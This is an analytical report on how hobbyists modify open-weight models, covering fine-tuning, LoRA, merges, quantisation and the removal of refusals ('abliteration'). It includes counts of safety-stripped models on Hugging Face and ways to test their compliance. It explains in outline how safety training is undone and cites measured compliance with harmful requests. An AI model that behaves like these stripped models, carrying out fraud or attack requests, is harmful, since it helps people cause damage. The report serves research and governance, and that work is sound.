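# Hobbyist modification of open-weight AI models: risks, research value and governance

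## What hobbyists do to open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have released such models. Thousands of amateurs and small teams download these models and retrain them on their own data, combine several into one, shrink them to fit a home computer, remove their tendency to refuse requests, or connect them to software that carries out tasks. Most of these people, loosely called hobbyists, work outside large AI developers for little or no pay.

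An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. A hobbyist who has only the weights can modify the trained model without seeing the data or code used to train it.

### Weights, training and the loss of control

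A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by a series of large tables of numbers (matrices), and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the entries in those tables. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training sets the weights automatically, in stages.

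In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the word that actually comes next gets a higher probability. This is how the weights come to encode grammar, programming, history and chemistry. After pre-training, the model continues whatever text it receives instead of acting as an assistant, and it doesn't reliably refuse requests. Later stages use far less data. Example conversations and ratings of answers train the model to follow instructions, and the part called safety training teaches it to decline some of them. NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* says that "legions of workers" at the big closed companies instruct models when and how to refuse.

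Safety training adjusts the same weights that pre-training set rather than adding a separate safeguard. It mostly changes whether the model gives an answer and leaves in place what the model learned earlier. Someone who can modify the weights can therefore undo it.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can also filter requests, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and replace the model when somebody finds a flaw. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that people download. A downloaded model works without an internet connection, and its developer cannot see what anyone asks it. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to download it. Existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original file, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, warns that released models cannot be recalled.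 The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if a developer trains its model not to hack, anybody in the world can then retrain it to hack.

Developers retain some legal control through licences. Lambert's survey of licences includes acceptable-use policies attached to Meta's Llama models, and terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma that allow Google to restrict use remotely. Google moved Gemma 4 to a permissive licence, and courts have tested little of this. It is hard to see how Google could enforce a remote restriction on a model stored on a disconnected laptop. The one real exception to the loss of oversight is hosting, though it does not help the developer. Many people rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it at home, and that company can log and filter requests much as the developer of a closed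 model does.

### The kinds of modification

Nearly everything a hobbyist does to a model's weights can be written as W′ = W + ΔW, where W is a table of original weights, ΔW is the change and W′ is the result. The techniques differ in where the change comes from and the resources needed to find it. The working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then adds training, quantisation or merging, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. They sorted the documented descendants into fine-tunes, adapters (mainly LoRA), merges and quantised copies.

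**Fine-tunes.** To fine-tune a model is to train it further on chosen data, such as a company's support emails, detective fiction or transcripts in Welsh. The resulting model is also called a fine-tune. Training starts from the published weights and adjusts them in small steps to make the text in the new data more probable. A full fine-tune can change every weight, and the main difficulty is the memory this requires. For each weight it trains, the usual method also stores a running average of the gradient (which way, and how steeply, the error changes when that weight changes) and another of the gradient squared. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 required 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, while a good home graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes at most. The fine-tuned model is also as large as the original. Full fine-tuning at home is therefore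 practical only for small models.

**LoRA.** Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed low-rank adaptation as the way round this. They guessed that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is small. Training leaves W frozen and adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

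LoRA trains fewer numbers because of the shape of its matrices. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a full matrix has inputs × outputs entries, while LoRA trains rank × (inputs + outputs). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as the 4096 × 4096 (about 16.8 million) in the full matrix.

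Hu and colleagues used LoRA on GPT-3, with a rank of 4 and only some of the tables adapted, and cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes to store, since they all share one original, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Quality held up on a set of eight language tasks, where RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million numbers, and 88.9 with full fine-tuning, which trained 355 million. These were small models by today's standards and fairly narrow tests, and they do not prove that every skill can be learned by training so few numbers, but people found LoRA good enough in practice. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that about half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early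 image generator, were adapters, and that adapters overwhelmingly dominate among derivatives of newer models such as Flux and Llama 3.

The frozen weights must still be held in memory during training, so hobbyists first store them at lower precision to save space. After training, they can share the small add-on by itself for others to load on top of the original model, or compute W + BA once and publish the result, which looks like an ordinary full model.

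**Merges.** A merge needs no training at all. Suppose two people have fine-tuned the same original, W₀, and produced W₁ and W₂. Subtracting W₀ from each leaves the change that each person's training made, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) named a task vector. The merged model is the original plus a weighted sum of those differences:

W′ = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

and so on for as many models as one likes. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states the rule in the same form for any number of tasks. Each λ is a plain number that the person merging picks. With a single fine-tune and λ = 1, the formula simply returns that fine-tune. Take one weight that stands at 0.50 in the original, at 0.58 in a model tuned for medical questions and at 0.46 in one tuned for storytelling. With both λs at 0.5, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52.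 The two changes pull in opposite directions here and partly cancel, which is one reason that merges can disappoint. They can also surprise: *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* found that a merged model was sometimes better at a task than the model fine-tuned for that task alone.

The parents must share an architecture, or the subtraction has no meaning. Other recipes stack whole layers copied from different parents instead of summing. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) describes a widely used toolkit for both methods. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the software reads the weight files, matches up tables by name and applies the chosen rule, with no retraining. It runs on an ordinary computer with enough memory and disk space. Merging lets someone without a dataset or a powerful graphics card try combining one person's coding model with another's fiction model.

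**Quantised copies.** Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A quantised copy rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted levels, often storing it in about four bits. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to roughly four, so that people can run it on a mid-range graphics card or a laptop, which is the purpose of quantising it. The change ΔW is only rounding error. It reduces accuracy somewhat, more as the precision falls, and making the copy takes little computing compared with training. IBM's open model Granite 3.1, one of the families that Laufer and colleagues traced, had eighteen direct descendants, thirteen of which were quantised copies.

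A producer makes a modified model, and a redistributor repackages it and uploads it again. Someone who makes a quantised copy is often a redistributor who had no part in making the original model. A popular fine-tune can have a single producer and a dozen redistributors.

**Safety-stripped models.** A safety-stripped model is one that someone has deliberately modified so that it no longer refuses requests. Users call these models "uncensored" or "abliterated", though "abliterated" strictly applies only when the maker removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, without retraining. The modified model answers the harmful requests that the original refused, as well as the harmless ones that the original had misjudged. The change adds no knowledge, so if the model learned little about a subject in pre-training, its answer will be fluent but may well be wrong.

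Modifying open-weight models has become much easier and cheaper. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Alice sells safety testing to model developers, so it benefits from concern about this, and a laptop at that price can hold only a small model. But NPR also describes an automated tool that can finish the job in minutes, which supports his broader point that the work has become easier.

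**Agent scaffolds.** The last kind of modification doesn't change the weights. An agent scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and take a series of actions. The software gives the model a goal and a list of permitted operations, such as searching the web, running a program or sending a message. The model outputs its choice of operation, and the software carries it out, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. This can run for hours. A hobbyist can write a simple scaffold in an afternoon, and the running cost is mostly electricity or rented computing time. People build scaffolds to sort their files, test code or control the lights. What a model can do in the world depends heavily on its scaffold, which can't be discovered by inspecting the weights.

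Hobbyists can freely combine these techniques. One person might fine-tune a model, a second merge it with others, a third remove the refusals, a fourth quantise the result, and a fifth run it inside a scaffold. Laufer and colleagues found five generations of models in the Granite family.

### How the practice grew

Lambert starts his timeline of key open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA, in February 2023, although Meta had released OPT in May 2022 and a large volunteer collaboration had released BLOOM that July. Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks, and within a few more weeks volunteers had the smaller versions running on laptops. The first fine-tunes that their makers labelled "uncensored" appeared that spring. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July, and the French company Mistral did the same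 with its 7B model in September, so hobbyists no longer had to rely on leaked weights.

In 2024, researchers reported that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in their internal activity. Hobbyists then began editing weights directly to remove that direction, a method called abliteration. From late 2025, automated tools handled the steps that had required judgement. NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

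The models themselves also improved over the same period. Lambert's timeline continues through DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI's gpt-oss that August to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Hobbyists who remove refusals today work with far more capable models than hobbyists had in 2023, and the removal takes less effort.

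### Why people do it

Most of what is known about motives is anecdotal, because people use these models on private machines. One motive is privacy. Someone who wants help with a medical worry, a legal dispute or a diary may prefer a model that sends nothing to a company. Others want role-play and fiction with sex or violence in it, which commercial services limit. Many are annoyed by refusals. NPR notes that users complain about chatbots refusing innocuous requests, and a novelist or a security tester may meet such refusals daily. Schwartz himself accepts that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, adds that the police could use one to simulate attacks.

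Defenders of open models often argue, with some justification, that a volunteer with a LoRA may be strongly motivated to support a language with fifty thousand speakers that a large company has little commercial reason to serve. However, Laufer and colleagues found that over three quarters of the models that list any language list English, with Chinese next at 4.4%, and that descendants tend to drift from multilingual support towards English alone. These findings rely on uploaders' patchy labels, and a handful of good models could matter a great deal to one community without noticeably changing the totals.

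Some hobbyists modify models out of curiosity. Changing a model and watching what happens is an absorbing way to learn how it works, and some people who start this way go on to publish research.

Principle is another motive. Lambert traces one strand of it to the free software movement of the 1980s, which held that users should be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, and share their changed versions. He lists resistance to concentrated power as a separate reason for wanting open models. For companies, principle and profit can be hard to tell apart. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, an essay that takes the case for openness seriously, points out that Nvidia gains when many firms train models and none is strong enough to build its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is sharing models.

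Some small operations also seek profit. Webb Wright (2026) reported in Gizmodo in October that a company selling access to an "unrestricted" model had launched a cheaper version the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites.

Some of the users are criminals. Alice's researchers found a user of a cybercrime forum asking how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls; another user recommended a tool that removes them automatically. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. Both cases show interest in such models, but neither shows that the model gave these people anything they could not have found elsewhere.

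### Weidmann's argument and the reply

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German programmer whose death NEWSru.co.il reported in December 2026, wrote one of the most popular tools for removing refusals. He defended it to NPR, saying that a model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use of it is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also objected that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which he thought created a stifling intellectual climate. He argued that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, that "will lock in power structures forever".

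The usual reply accepts that a model is a tool but argues that easy modification lets more people misuse it. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, stresses that copies of an open-weight model spread quickly and that changing its behaviour takes little expertise or money. Capable criminals could always have removed a model's safeguards, but an automated tool and thousands of ready-made downloads extend that ability to people who would have given up at the first technical obstacle. On this view, the tool's neutrality is irrelevant because what matters is how much effort someone with bad intentions needs to get a usable answer.

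The strength of that reply depends on Weidmann's comparison with search. If a stripped model only repeats what a search engine would find, making it easier to use changes little, but the comparison fails if the model can plan, correct a user's mistakes and adapt to their circumstances. Hunter also worries that some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who describes a violent plan, which has no close parallel in search. He was describing demonstrations, which can't settle the empirical questions of how often this happens and whether it sways anyone.

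The argument about power is harder to dismiss, but it proves less than Weidmann wanted. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* accepts that a plurality of models may reduce the concentration of power. But plurality requires many developers with different ideas of what models should refuse, and not obviously models that refuse nothing. Hobbyists also depend on a few large firms to publish the weights, and the strongest systems stay closed, so removing a model's refusals leaves much of the imbalance in place. An answer available to Weidmann, for at least some of this, is that a freedom to modify models creates another privileged group if only experts can exercise it. Anyone who finds that persuasive has to accept that the ease of use he wanted for curious and principled people would be equally available to scammers.

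### Who counts as a hobbyist

A hobbyist is someone working outside a large AI developer, usually unpaid or with little funding, whatever their purpose. Some cases are hard to classify.

A student who fine-tunes a model on a home computer for a course project is clearly a hobbyist. A doctoral student who does the same work on a university cluster, under a professor with a large grant, is closer to an institutional researcher, though the files they upload may be indistinguishable. Independent researchers fall in between. Some live on small grants and publish careful papers, and may also release a role-play model at the weekend.

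A start-up that sells a stripped model is no longer a hobbyist, even if it has two employees and began as one person's side project, because it has customers and revenue. If it runs the model on its own servers, it also has much of the control that the original developer gave up by publishing the weights, since it can see requests, keep records and close accounts. It may choose not to do these things, but a regulator has a business it can deal with.

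Criminals are a different sort of category because they are defined by what they do with a model, not by their skill or funding. A fraudster who removes a model's safeguards alone at home fits the description of a hobbyist, except that the word suggests innocence. Probably more often, a fraudster downloads a model that someone else has modified. That person may be a teenager who was tired of refusals, and may have no contact with the fraudster.

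## How to count modified models and trace who makes them

Nobody keeps a register of modified models, so every published total comes from someone searching a hosting site, nearly always Hugging Face, and deciding which results to keep. One count of safety-stripped models on the site in March 2026 came to 12,360 entries, and another less than three months later came to just over 6,000. The two counts included different things, so both can be right.

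### From a search to a total

The larger figure comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). 10a Labs is an AI security company, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, but it explains its method clearly enough to check. It counted repositories, which are pages on Hugging Face that hold a model's files, its tags and usually a description called a model card. The same model can appear in many repositories, uploaded by different people.

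10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and through everything published by 15 producers it already knew to be prolific. This gave 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted each candidate into one of five groups, and 10a Labs discarded the 5,367 (about 30%) that GPT-5 classed as false positives. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 178 datasets and three kinds of model: 3,471 original safety-stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models (two thirds of the total) and 547 merges.

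GPT-5 sorted the candidates once, and no person checked a sample. 10a Labs did not measure precision (the share of accepted entries that belong in the count) or recall (the share of entries belonging in the count that GPT-5 accepted). If GPT-5 had wrongly accepted a tenth of the 12,360 and wrongly rejected a tenth of the 5,367, the corrected figure would be 12,360 − 1,236 + 537, or about 11,700. Errors of that size would change the total little, but they could have a larger effect on the split between originals and copies, because GPT-5 had to judge from a description whose work each model was.

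Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tested three methods for such sorting on 2,436 models whose status they had already established. Searching a model's description for telltale words gave the right answer 74% of the time, and having a language model read the same description raised that to 85%. Their own method reached 99% by also linking each model to the parent models and training data named in its description, then inferring the status of unlabelled models from their neighbours. One description, for instance, didn't mention safeguards but named a training set known to contain harmful material.

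The 85% came from Llama 3.3, an older and weaker model than GPT-5, so 10a Labs probably did better. But the test was also easier than the real task because it left out doubtful cases. Half the test models were already listed or tagged as uncensored, and the other half came from established organisations that described their safety training. Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the models their method had labelled uncensored, and judged all 84 to be uncensored.

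### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors of safety-stripped models. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed, so the two groups together comprise roughly 1,800 separate accounts. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so about one user in ten thousand publishes these models or copies of them.

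About 61% of producers published only one model, and together they made less than a fifth of the originals. The 22 most prolific accounts made 31% of the originals, or nearly fifty each on average.

Copying is even more concentrated. Three accounts uploaded 52% of the copies, and the busiest uploaded 2,905, or 36%. That account takes public requests for models to convert and does much of the work automatically. Some redistributors offer conversion as a general service and convert stripped models along with all the others. The third-largest account has uploaded more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which 364 were in the count. (10a Labs puts stripped models at 6% of that account's output, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%.) Another large redistributor is a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers.

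An account may belong to a team rather than one person. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) treated the busiest account as a single contributor, but 10a Labs found that the account describes itself as a team and that the owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to that team. If that claim is true, one team made 40% of all the copies. Producers may also be paid. A company that sells access to unrestricted models commissioned one from a prolific producer with hobbyist origins, and community redistributors then uploaded 73 copies of it.

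10a Labs reports that each original was repackaged 2.4 times on average (8,164 copies divided by 3,471 originals). One producer raises this average, with 192 originals that other people copied about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9. Many originals presumably have no copies.

Copying a model is not suspicious in itself. Most direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, an ordinary model, were also quantised copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, one group that repackages models for home use received 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for DeepSeek. 10a Labs doesn't report how often people repackage ordinary models, so its figure of 2.4 can't show that stripped models spread unusually widely.

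To trace a modified copy to its source, a researcher reads the parent named on its model card, opens the parent's card, and repeats this until a card names no parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses this method to credit downloads to the original developer, taking the first parent listed when a merge has several. A download of a Qwen model with its refusals removed therefore counts towards Alibaba instead of whoever uploaded the copy. The person who removed the refusals is usually somewhere between the two in the chain, so a researcher interested in that person has to examine each step.

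Tracing is also incomplete because uploaders write the model cards. In the 10a Labs data, 6.3% of entries had no identifiable base model, and most of these were copies of models with invented names. About 21% of the originals had no indication of how their makers had removed the refusals. Comparing the weight files would help identify exact duplicates but would help less with quantised copies, because rounding changes the stored numbers.

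### The rise after automation

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Weidmann's automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The data contained no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 over the same period. Of the people who used the tool, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

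The tool clearly contributed to the increase, but the figures don't show that it caused all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 of the 338 a month. That leaves more than 150 a month not attributed to the tool, well above the earlier 89, though some of their producers may have used it without mentioning it. The 89 is also an average over nearly two years and may understate the rate just before the tool arrived. Finally, a search finds only pages that are still online, so the earlier months omit models deleted before March 2026, which makes the rise look steeper than it was.

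Sokhansanj found that growth in new uploads had slowed by the summer of 2025, and linked the slowdown to fewer notable new base models. An existing upward trend is therefore a poor explanation for a jump in November.

The models that people chose to modify changed too. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uploads in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since moved between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, 38% of entries were built on Chinese models and 57% on Western ones. Most of the growth came from Alibaba's Qwen family. In Sokhansanj's separate data, Qwen's share also rose, from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% after it.

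10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, and individual producers' choices support that. The most copied producer took 61% of its base models from Chinese developers, while two other prolific producers took 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. The quarterly shares count originals, copies, merges and datasets, so a prolific redistributor can shift them. They also don't measure where the producers live.

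The size of modified models has changed less than one might expect from the growth of the leading open-weight models. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41% of the entries. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion weights, in about 1,750 repositories. A large part of any count of modified models therefore consists of models far less capable than the best open-weight releases.

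### Why the published totals disagree

Journalists have mostly counted models by their labels. NPR reported the number listed as "abliterated". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) used that label and two others. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for a longer list of words, then used rules to keep only models that generate text. The results, in date order, appear to show the number of modified models growing, collapsing and recovering.

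| Source | Date | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | One label | about 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models inferred to lack safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching a list of words | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Search results sorted by GPT-5, including datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | One label | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Three labels | over 6,500 |

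The three research counts agree much more closely once copies are removed. Lin and colleagues identified 8,647 of their 11,598 models as compressed versions, leaving 2,951. At least 4,609 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories used a file format designed for running models on home computers, leaving about 4,000. The 10a Labs originals and merges come to 4,018. The subtraction is rough, since some originals appear in that home-computer format and some copies don't. Even so, the gap between the highest and lowest totals shrinks from nearly 4,000 to about 1,000, and the totals no longer fall and then rise.

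The remaining differences are partly due to definitions. Lin and colleagues looked for models without safeguards and included models that never had any, some of them from 2022. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which brings in models tuned for fiction that may still refuse dangerous requests. The 10a Labs count starts in 2024, so it omits the first wave of "uncensored" fine-tunes.

The label counts are lower because they depend on what uploaders chose to call their models. A search for "abliterated" misses models whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning, unless the uploader used the word loosely. It does find copies, which usually keep the original's name. Adding two more labels and two more months of uploads raised the total only from over 6,000 to over 6,500, most likely because many models carry more than one label. The totals for individual labels therefore can't be added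 together.

For the same reason, the tenfold rise since 2024 that NPR reports overstates the growth in safety-stripped models as a whole. At the average rate of 89 a month, producers had made roughly 1,100 originals in the 10a Labs data by the end of 2024. By March 2026 they had made 3,471, about three times as many. Abliteration was new in 2024 and has since taken share from other methods. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models in July 2025, against 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those stripped in other ways, according to NCITE research cited by NPR.

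Figures from interested parties should be checked in the same way. The law firm Akerman repeats the tool creator's claim that people had used it to make over 3,500 model variants, with 13 million downloads. The 10a Labs data implies that people had made only about 800 original variants with the tool by early March 2026. Later uploads would explain some of the difference, and copies could explain the rest.

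A count of how many times someone has removed a model's safeguards and published the result should start from the 3,471 originals. The copies matter for counting how many pages a host would have to find.

### Downloads are not users

Downloads are even more concentrated than uploads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across his 8,608 repositories, though about a tenth of the repositories had no download data. The top five accounts received 60.6% of these downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%, although those twenty hosted only 54% of the repositories.

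Summaries of this result don't match the data. The abstract of Sokhansanj's paper attributes "over 60%" of downloads to the top 5% of providers. That would be about 65 of the 1,303 accounts in the data, but twenty of them alone had 85.8% of downloads, so the abstract greatly understates the concentration. 10a Labs repeats the 5% figure but misreports the share of downloads as a share of models.

Download counts don't show how many people downloaded a model. Hugging Face publishes no figures per user, and someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each day downloads it each day. Automated software also raises the count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of a small, old Meta model that a popular program downloads whenever its developers test their code. Hugging Face supplied stricter figures for that study, with at most one download per user per model per day, but Sokhansanj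 had only the public totals. Download counts can also be too low, because one person can download a file and pass it to a hundred others.

The choice of which models to include can outweigh all of this. Lin and colleagues reported an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total, four times Sokhansanj's figure. Three models released by Mistral itself accounted for 42.5 million of those downloads, nearly as many as Sokhansanj's entire collection. Using the 179 million to measure demand for stripped models would therefore count many downloads of ordinary Mistral releases.

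It is also unclear whether people mostly download originals or copies. Sokhansanj found that repositories marked as quantised received only 10.1% of downloads, but the busiest account in his data, which also leads the 10a Labs list of redistributors, received 21.5% by itself. The 10.1% is probably much too low, most likely because of poor labelling. He inferred precision from tags and names, and treated anything unmarked as full precision.

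### The share of all models, and what a search can't find

Hugging Face hosted over two million models when Sokhansanj collected his data. The 10a Labs total is about 0.6% of that number, and its originals alone are under 0.2%. In September 2026, Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, put the number of models at more than three million, which would lower the total's share to 0.4%. 10a Labs finished collecting its data between those two dates, so half a percent is a fair estimate of the total's share.

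The percentage is small partly because the total includes image generators, speech recognisers and a vast number of abandoned uploads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site in 2025 had fewer than 200 downloads each. Stripped models would make up a larger share of the text models that people use, though none of these counts measures that share.

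Lin and colleagues searched five smaller platforms for the 11,598 models they had found on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them, a third, on at least one. The platforms' separate totals add up to 4,305 because some models appear on several. Since the researchers searched only for models they already knew from Hugging Face, their results would not include a model published solely on a Chinese platform. Commercial hosting seems to add few models. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to many companies' models.

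None of these methods can count models that people modify privately and never upload. With automated tools, some people who would once have downloaded someone else's stripped model can now make their own. The number of public repositories could therefore level off or even fall while the number of people using stripped models keeps growing.

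## How to test what a modification changed

Finding out what a modification did requires running the model. A label such as "abliterated" or "coding assistant" describes what the model's maker intended, and the result can be quite different. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested fine-tunes published on Hugging Face. A small Llama model listed as "abliterated" scored only about 2 points out of 100 below the original on safety, while a Qwen model tuned for programming scored more than 13 points below its original.

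### Comparing a model with its parent

The assessor first needs to identify the exact parent model, including its size, its version, and whether its developer had already trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A comparison with the wrong parent can mislead. For example, DeepSeek made its 14-billion-weight version of R1 by fine-tuning a pre-trained Qwen model on text from the much larger R1. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that this model carried out 39% of harmful requests, while Alibaba's own Qwen assistant of the same size carried out at most 18%. The difference doesn't show that DeepSeek's training removed refusals, because the pre-trained Qwen model had no reliable refusals to remove.

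The assessor then gives both models the same requests under the same conditions. If the modified model is a four-bit quantised copy, the parent should be too, or the effects of rounding get mixed up with those of the modification. Models answer with some randomness, so each request needs several attempts. The standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request also affect its answers. Han and Takahashi gave every model instructions to refuse unsafe requests. Someone who runs a stripped model at home may give it no such instructions, so it may well comply more often than it did in their test.

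Willingness, ability and side effects need separate scores. Willingness is the compliance rate on harmful requests. Ability is the score on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or code that has to run. Side effects include refusing harmless requests, giving unpleasant answers to ordinary questions, and producing gibberish. With only a willingness score, a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for people who publish models. It includes comparing the modified model with the base model and checking whether any safeguards were lost.

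### How often stripped models comply

Sokhansanj measured how willing 20 modified models and five unmodified ones were to answer harmful requests. He had DeepSeek's R1 draft the requests, edited them by hand and kept 50, covering crime, bias, misinformation and breaches of EU and Chinese rules. He avoided the well-known safety test sets because makers of modified models may have used them in training. All but three of the requests made no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 classified the responses, and both partial and full answers counted as compliance.

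The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving bias. The 19.2% figure probably overstates how often the unmodified models would help with a crime, since they complied most readily with requests that are sensitive mainly under Chinese rules, such as one for a feed that promotes criticism of China's "zero-Covid" policy.

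Judging by their names, only four of the 20 modified models have their exact parent among the five unmodified ones. The 61-point gap is therefore a difference between two groups and doesn't measure what each modification did to a particular model. But the gap is so wide that better matching probably wouldn't narrow it much.

Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between size and compliance. A model with 14 billion weights, the smallest size he tested, came sixth, and a copy quantised to five bits came second. But the test left out the models of around 8 billion weights that hobbyists modify most. And with 50 requests, a model with a true compliance rate of 80% could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91%, so the ranking of individual models is not very reliable.

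*Uncensored Open-weight Models* quotes a compliance rate of 74.1% from the same project. That figure comes from a version that Sokhansanj posted in September 2025, a month before the journal article. The two versions cover the same 20 modified models but use different judges. In the earlier one, a DeepSeek model sorted the answers. For the article, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers himself and compared five possible judges with his labels. On whether a model had complied, the DeepSeek model's labels matched his 89.0% of the time and GPT-5's matched 99.7%, so he switched to GPT-5. The average compliance rate for unmodified models hardly changed from 18.8%, but the average for modified models rose by almost six points.

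The change of judge is the most likely explanation, although he may also have revised some of the requests. The better figure to quote is 80.0%, but only one person did the human check. Anyone using it should also read the journal's two-page notice from January 2026 about *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

### Willingness is not ability

A compliance rate measures how often a model tries to help. How much help the user gets depends also on whether the answer is right:

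help ≈ chance of an answer × chance that the answer is correct

In an invented example, a small model with its safeguards removed answers 95% of harmful requests and gets 20% of those answers right, so it answers 19% of the requests correctly (0.95 × 0.2). A much stronger model with its safeguards intact answers 20% of the requests and gets 90% of those answers right, so it answers 18% correctly (0.2 × 0.9). A compliance test would make the small model look nearly five times as dangerous, even though the two models give correct answers about equally often.

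If someone strips the refusals from the strong model so that it too answers 95% of requests, its figure rises from 0.18 to 0.855. If the small model also answered 20% of requests before its modification, its figure rose only from 0.04 to 0.19. On these numbers, stripping the strong model adds more than four times as much help as stripping the small one, but a count of stripped models gives both the same weight.

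The formula is crude. It assumes each request is a single question with a right answer, and it leaves out how serious the harm would be. An expert might correct a mistake that a beginner would follow. The formula also doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the person could have found without the model.

Some measurements separate willingness from ability. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a study in which a modification made a model much more willing to comply with unsafe requests but barely more useful. Its unsafe compliance rose from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment that Young cites, researchers trained models to refuse harmless subjects, so that they could safely check the answers, and then used trick prompts to get past the refusals. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. That experiment tested prompts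 rather than changes to the weights, but it shows that a model can stop refusing and still give poor answers.

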